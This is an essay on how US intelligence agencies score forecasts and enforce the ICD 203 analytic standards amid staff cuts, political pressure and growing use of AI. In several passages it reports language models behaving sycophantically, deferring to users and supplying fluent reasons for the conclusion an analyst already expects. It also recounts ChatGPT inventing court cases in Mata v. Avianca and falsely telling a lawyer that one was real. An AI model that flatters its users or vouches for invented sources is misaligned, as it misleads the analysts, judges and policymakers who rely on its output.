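A quarter of the judgments were explanations, such as why a government had acted, and these often concern hidden facts. For example, a neighboring country's leaders may keep secret for decades whether they decided in February to invade, or they may never have decided anything. Even ordinary forecasts can take a year to resolve, and by then the analyst may have moved to another assignment.

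Scoring forecasts of short-term indicators is the best partial answer. On Monday the border analyst put the chance that the field hospitals would leave by Friday at 40%. They stayed, so the forecast scores 0.16, and the analyst gets some feedback within the week. Several such forecasts a month would soon make a usable record. But they test only part of the judgment, because an analyst who predicts hospital movements well may still misread a leader's intentions.

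Vague wording is easier to fix. Before anyone forecasts, the agency can write a resolution rule like this one:

> Will at least 500 soldiers of the regular army cross the border without the neighbour's consent by midnight on 1 April? A named reviewer outside the branch will decide by 15 April from imagery and official statements. If the evidence is unclear, the question is void.

Some forecasting questions will have to be voided. Metaculus writes questions as a business, yet it voided 30 of the 327 in its spring 2026 tournament, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. An agency should expect a similar rate or worse, and should keep a list of voided questions so that nobody can quietly drop the embarrassing ones.

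Analysts can also improve their average by choosing easy questions. Scores of 0.25 on ten hard forecasts look poor. If the analyst adds 90 forecasts that each give a 1% chance of the army invading the next day, and it never invades, the average falls to 0.025. Someone else should therefore choose the questions, and the agency should compare forecasters only on questions they all answered. Metaculus similarly scores each forecaster against the others on the same question.

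Warnings are harder to score fairly. Suppose an analyst gives an invasion a 70% chance, the government exposes the plan publicly, and the army withdraws. The forecast scores 0.49, although it may have prevented a war. The analyst could instead forecast what will happen if the government does nothing, but that question becomes void as soon as the government acts. Some of the most valuable warnings will therefore never get a fair score, and an agency that punished analysts for bad scores would teach them to warn less.

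The Brier score also ignores how much harm a mistake does. Over the 20 build-ups on the border, an analyst who always said 5% would score 0.0475, and one who always said 0% would score 0.0500. The second score is only 0.0025 worse, even though that analyst would have told policymakers that the one real invasion was impossible.

Good overall scores can also hide poor calibration in a particular subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An agency that averaged its scores across elections, trade and war might never notice that its forecasts about war were badly calibrated.

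### Why agencies seldom keep score

Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they don't know how good their forecasts are or in which direction they are biased. Riehle noted that ODNI's evaluators leave accuracy out when they score products.

Mandel and Barnes give four reasons why intelligence agencies rarely score their forecasts. Analysts seldom use numbers, and many resist doing so. Agencies don't routinely record what happened. Researchers only recently offered clear guidance on measuring the quality of intelligence judgments. Some people in the agencies may also be nervous about what a scorecard would show.

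The practical obstacles look manageable. The Canadian analysts put numbers in their internal drafts and left them out of the finished reports, so readers saw no change. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) describes a prediction market with participants from across an intelligence community, which shows that officials will put numbers on events when they have somewhere to do it. Publishing the results could be risky because a list of questions could tell an adversary what the agency is watching, but an agency can keep scores without publishing them.

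Nervousness about being scored is harder to remove, since a record of misses could reach a legislature or a newspaper. The Canadian results should be somewhat reassuring, although a unit that agrees to have its forecasts scored may well be better at forecasting than most.

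## Who enforces the standards, and what wears them down?

Each US agency grades its own analytic products against ICD 203. ODNI reviews products from all the agencies and reports to Congress, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints in confidence. The directive sets no penalty for a product that falls short. Penalties might help, but lawyers kept citing invented cases through 2025 even as judges fined them for it. ODNI had lost almost half its staff by July 2026, analysts report more political pressure, and a language model can produce the expected headings and caveats in seconds. People who want to protect good analysis disagree about whether to leave the standards alone, shorten them, or add rules on AI.

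### Graders, reports and an ombuds

Under ODNI's ICD 203, the head of each agency must make sure the agency's products meet the standards. The agency runs its own grading programme, sends ODNI a status report every year and names someone to respond to analysts' concerns. An amendment that follows a change in the National Security Act also requires annual training for analysts.

ODNI's deputy director for mission integration runs a second layer of review. Each year the deputy's office picks regions or subjects, grades products about them from across the agencies, and prepares the findings for Congress. It also checks that the agencies' own review programmes are compatible with this wider one.

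ODNI uses the results mainly for training, drawing lessons from weak products and picking out good ones to teach from. This is a sensible way to improve a workforce over several years, but it gives analysts little reason to open one more report when they have only an hour left.

An ombuds is an official who looks into complaints independently of the complainer's managers. Suppose a branch chief tells the border analyst to delete the sentence about blood supplies because it "muddies the message". The analyst must normally complain within their own agency first, but can go to ODNI's ombuds if that fails or if they believe the agency won't keep their name secret. The ombuds can advise, arbitrate, make recommendations or open an inquiry, but the directive gives the ombuds no power to put the sentence back.

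The ombuds is also less independent than a judge. The ombuds cannot hold another job at ODNI, but reports to the same deputy director who runs the reviews. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021), a former ombuds, calls objectivity a core ethic that all analysts and their managers should uphold. The ombuds depends on that ethic because a recommendation works only if someone senior is willing to follow it.

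### What has changed since January 2025

The directive still contains these duties, but fewer people remain to carry them out. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut her office by more than 40%. ODNI (2025) said this would save over $700 million a year and make the office more agile and efficient. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026), the workforce fell from about 2,000 in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, and then to little more than half its original size in July. Many of those who left in the last round returned to the agencies that had lent them.

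The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, reported that roughly 50 staff were removed in less than a week under Bill Pulte, who ran the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for part of the summer.

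The published figures don't count the people who grade products separately, so the effect on the reviews is uncertain. An office that loses half its graders can review half as many products or put fewer graders on each. In the study by Marcoci and colleagues described earlier, reliability fell from 0.61 with three graders to 0.37 with one. If AI lets analysts write twice as many products while the number of graders halves, the share that gets a proper review falls to a quarter of what it was.

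Some of this may be temporary. Jay Clayton took over as director in August, after telling senators that the office should concentrate on oversight and coordination, as IANS's *Trump's DNI pick vows leaner spy office, stronger coordination* (2026) reports. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays a New York Times account of Clayton cancelling several of his predecessors' projects and trying to restore the office's traditional functions. By November he was asking some former staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which quotes NBC News. Reviewing products is a form of oversight, so there is a decent case for assigning returning staff to it.

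### What the AI directive adds

ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governs the AI that agencies build, buy or use. It cites the intelligence authorization act for 2023 as part of its legal basis. Avril Haines, President Biden's director of national intelligence, signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI later amended it to reflect President Trump's executive orders on diversity programmes, but left its rules on AI-assisted analysis in the text.

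| Rule in ICD 505 | How it helps a reviewer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI | There is a person to question | Whether that person can explain the judgment |
| Recipients must know when AI produced or "substantially influenced" data, unless secrecy prevents it | A reason to look harder | How much influence counts as substantial |
| Agencies must audit their AI periodically | The audit may expose an unreliable tool | What happened in one analyst's conversation |
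| AI must let staff follow ICD 203 and ICD 206 where relevant | The tool should preserve links to sources | Whether the analyst opens them |

The directive also calls for a central register of models and for continuing tests to catch unexpected changes in performance. These could be valuable to an agency that tests a model in March and receives an updated version in June, because the new version might defer to its users more readily.

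Most of the directive doesn't apply to a free public chatbot that an agency hasn't modified and that staff use on the same terms as the public. ODNI can hardly audit every website, but the exemption means that the least supervised tools aren't subject to the audit or the notice to readers.

Sycophancy falls into a gap between the two directives. ICD 505 covers unintended bias in AI outputs and refers "analytic bias" to ICD 203, but ODNI wrote ICD 203 with the analyst's own bias in mind. When the border analyst lowers an estimate from 30% to 15% after a long conversation with a model, an auditor can find that the model worked normally and a grader can find that the product labels its assumptions, but neither has to examine what happened in the conversation.

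### The pressure to be quick

Three 2026 essays in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, bear on how fast analysts should work and what they lose by hurrying. Edmondson describes "selection effects" in digital platforms and calls the pressures "structural rather than intentional". If a platform shows policymakers short, finished items first, quick analysts get readers, while slow ones are asked where their work is. Over time, both could learn that the job rewards speed, even if no one orders them to be shallow.

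Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried about moving too slowly. *Software-Defined Intelligence* argues that customers' demands require radical change in how agencies work, and that without it agencies may become obsolete before they notice. The case rests partly on competition. Schlickenmaier had pointed out in *Agile Analysis* (2023) that companies analysing satellite images led the public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. Policymakers who can buy an answer sooner may not wait for a better one.

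Defenders of rigour sometimes undervalue this argument. If a government must decide by six o'clock whether to call up its reserves, a report that arrives at eight is too late to help, however well the analyst sourced it. ICD 203 makes timeliness one of its five main standards and lets agencies adapt the others to the production schedule.

Deadlines affect some parts of the work more than others. An analyst in a hurry will still write a main message and a probability, because the reader would notice if they were missing, but will skip the search for reports that disagree or the three-minute check of the date on the leave schedules. Pfaff warns that under time pressure an analyst may accept a model's text uncritically. The reader can't easily object, because they have, in Martin's terms, delegated the work, and they can no more inspect how the analyst did it than they can inspect the missiles.

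*Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an essay in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, claims that the constraint has moved "from capability to tradecraft". That seems right, but it supports either trimming the tradecraft or using the time a model saves to do the checks it can't do. An agency that uses all the saved time to produce more has chosen to trim the tradecraft without discussing it.

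### When the right form costs nothing

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". People could tick boxes long before language models existed, but doing so takes less effort with them.

Language models have raised compliance with the standard on alternative explanations, but the grade for meeting it no longer means much. A section on alternative explanations used to take about an hour to write, so a reviewer could infer something about the analyst from its presence. To use invented numbers, if 80% of careful analysts and only 20% of careless ones wrote such a section, a reviewer who started at even odds could be 80% sure that the author of one was careful. Now that a model writes the section on request, perhaps 95% of careful analysts and 90% of careless ones include it, and the same reviewer can be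 only 51% sure.

The new section might still help the reader if the alternatives are good. But it is no longer evidence that the analyst thought about the problem, and neither is a labelled assumption or a neat paragraph on uncertainty. Page references are better evidence because anyone can check whether they are wrong. For example, a West Midlands Police report on visiting football fans was found to include a match that never took place.

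Pfaff thinks existing frameworks don't explain how to audit AI's influence, and proposes marking which parts came from AI, describing the prompts, requiring dissent, using several models, and keeping audit logs. Required dissent is the most likely to become a formality, because a model can write a dissent as easily as it wrote the draft. A log of prompts is harder to fake, but a reviewer with 12 products to check won't read 40 pages of chat for each.

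The most promising item on Pfaff's list is the after-action review, in which the agency goes back to judgments that turned out wrong and asks whether AI contributed. The review starts from a known mistake, so the reviewers know where in the log to look. It should also include some judgments that turned out right, because otherwise the agency may blame a habit that was just as common in its successes.

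### What penalties have done in court

Lawyers face a version of the same problem, and courts can punish them for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. The judge also ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

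Many later fines in the United States were also in the low thousands of dollars. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment weren't enough. The judge removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn*, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, rather than fining them.

The number of incidents did not fall in 2025. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin passed 500 cases worldwide by that November, and he went from finding a few a month to a few a day.

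Penalties may still work despite the rise in incidents. Far more people were using AI by then, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for invented cases. If use grew tenfold while incidents grew fivefold, the risk per use would have halved. Many of the people caught were also representing themselves and had no licence to lose.

The courts' main advantage may be that they are more likely to detect false citations. Legal citations are public, the opposing lawyer gains by finding a false one, and the judge doesn't work for either side. The citations in an intelligence product are secret, no opponent checks them, and the person who approves the product may also have requested it. An agency could create an opponent by giving a reviewer from another office a few hours a week to look for false citations, and crediting that reviewer for each one found.

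Even then, the reviewer would catch false citations but not the reports that a model left out.

### When the person in charge wants agreement

A manager can train an analyst much as raters train a model. If the branch chief approves every draft that calls a military build-up an exercise and sends the others back for "more work", the analyst learns which answer avoids the extra work, even though nobody has given an order. The analyst may then tell the model what the chief expects, and the model may supply fluent reasons for it, which the chief takes for the analyst's independent view. All three then support the same conclusion, possibly with no more evidence than there was at the start.

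Several accounts from 2026 suggest that this pressure has grown at the top of the US system. *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January. He said there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitate to write on controversial topics, and that an official survey showed that the workforce felt political pressure in 2025. At least two of the analysts the administration fired had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela.

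The CIA ombudsman's annual survey found something similar. According to a report by Shane Harris in The Atlantic, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis rose significantly after Trump returned to office. The survey was voluntary, the results aren't public, and it isn't clear how many people answered. Himes is an opponent of the administration who plans to investigate it. Still, two surveys from inside the system had similar results.

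The administration, by contrast, says it is removing politics from intelligence. A 2025 ODNI fact sheet states that Gabbard removed the council's former leaders for leaking classified information. The Daily Signal reports that she revoked 37 security clearances over alleged politicisation, leaks or "intentional egregious violations of tradecraft standards". Pulte wrote in July that national intelligence was working more efficiently than ever. Some former officials agree that ODNI had grown far beyond what Congress intended.

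Analysts can be biased against a president, and a director who finds a slanted product should correct it. In its fact sheet, ODNI justifies closing the council's long-range forecasting group partly by alleging that a draft report broke tradecraft standards to push an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Breaking the standards would be a fault, but running counter to the president's priorities isn't, because ODNI's own directive, ICD 203, forbids analysts to shape their assessments to suit any policy.

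The CIA's withdrawal or revision of 19 products raises the same difficulty. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* reports that the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, chose the 19 after reviewing hundreds. The CIA says it did this to remove bias. Several former officials read the three products that the CIA published in redacted form and questioned the grounds for the decision.

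Even if all 19 are faulty, the exercise could still teach analysts the wrong lesson. In a set of 200 products, the leadership might dislike the conclusions of half, and 10% of each half might have serious faults. A reviewer who read only the unwelcome half would find ten bad products and withdraw each for a good reason, but analysts would notice that only products with unwelcome conclusions were withdrawn. As in the earlier number game experiment, genuine examples mislead because of how they were chosen. This doesn't show that the board chose this way, but outsiders can't rule it out from three redacted products.

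To clear itself of the suspicion, an agency could choose products for review at random. It could also give graders two versions of a practice product, with equally good evidence but opposite conclusions, and compare the scores.

Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that the firings and revoked clearances are teaching analysts that only silence will protect their jobs. Curlee spent 20 years as a CIA analyst and worked in Trump's White House until 2025. If Curlee is right, most of the mechanisms in ICD 203 fail, because graders can't score assessments that analysts were afraid to start. The best available check is a list of planned assessments, fixed at the start of the year and shared with the congressional committees. If an agency planned six assessments on a war and delivered two, someone can ask about the other four.

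### Keep the standards, amend them or cut them down?

The case for leaving ICD 203 alone is that its requirements, such as supporting judgments with evidence, apply whether a person or a model wrote the draft. ICD 505 already makes staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI. Stable wording also lets ODNI compare this year's scores with those from before language models, which it would need to do to find out whether the models had helped. The political argument is that reopening the directive to add a paragraph on AI could also expose its paragraph on independence to revision.

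Those who want amendments reply that accountability is weak if the analyst can't explain the work. The Belfer Center wanted the directive to make clear who owns AI-assisted analysis. The article in The Cipher Brief would extend the standards to cover AI data inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and would build the standards into the tools. It acknowledges that ICD 505 has begun to close the gap. No reviewer could check the Belfer Center's proposed rule on independent judgment. A better version would count the judgment as the analyst's own, whoever wrote the text, if the analyst could defend it in something like the oral examination of a thesis. The analyst would sit down with a reviewer for ten minutes, without the model, and explain why the figure is 30% and not 50%, and which report would change it.

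That takes time, which is the simplifiers' main complaint. The same article notes that relevance to the decision-maker comes fifth among nine tradecraft standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, while the rules for endnotes are about as detailed as a publisher's style manual. It cites Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession, who saw intelligence as knowledge for the purpose of action. On this view, an accurate product fails if nobody uses it, so an agency protects nothing by perfecting its endnotes while ministers consult a commercial chatbot.

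The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further and proposes no longer treating the finished product as the main deliverable. It predicts that an AI-based process will make accuracy measurable and fit each reader's needs.

Measuring accuracy would be a large improvement, because ODNI's evaluators currently leave it out. Fitting the analysis to each reader is riskier. The format and the choice of questions can safely vary, but if "useful" comes to mean whatever the reader rates highly, analysts will learn to please their readers, as language models learned to please their raters. The simplifiers could avoid most of this problem by never asking readers whether they liked the answer, only whether the product arrived in time and addressed their decision.
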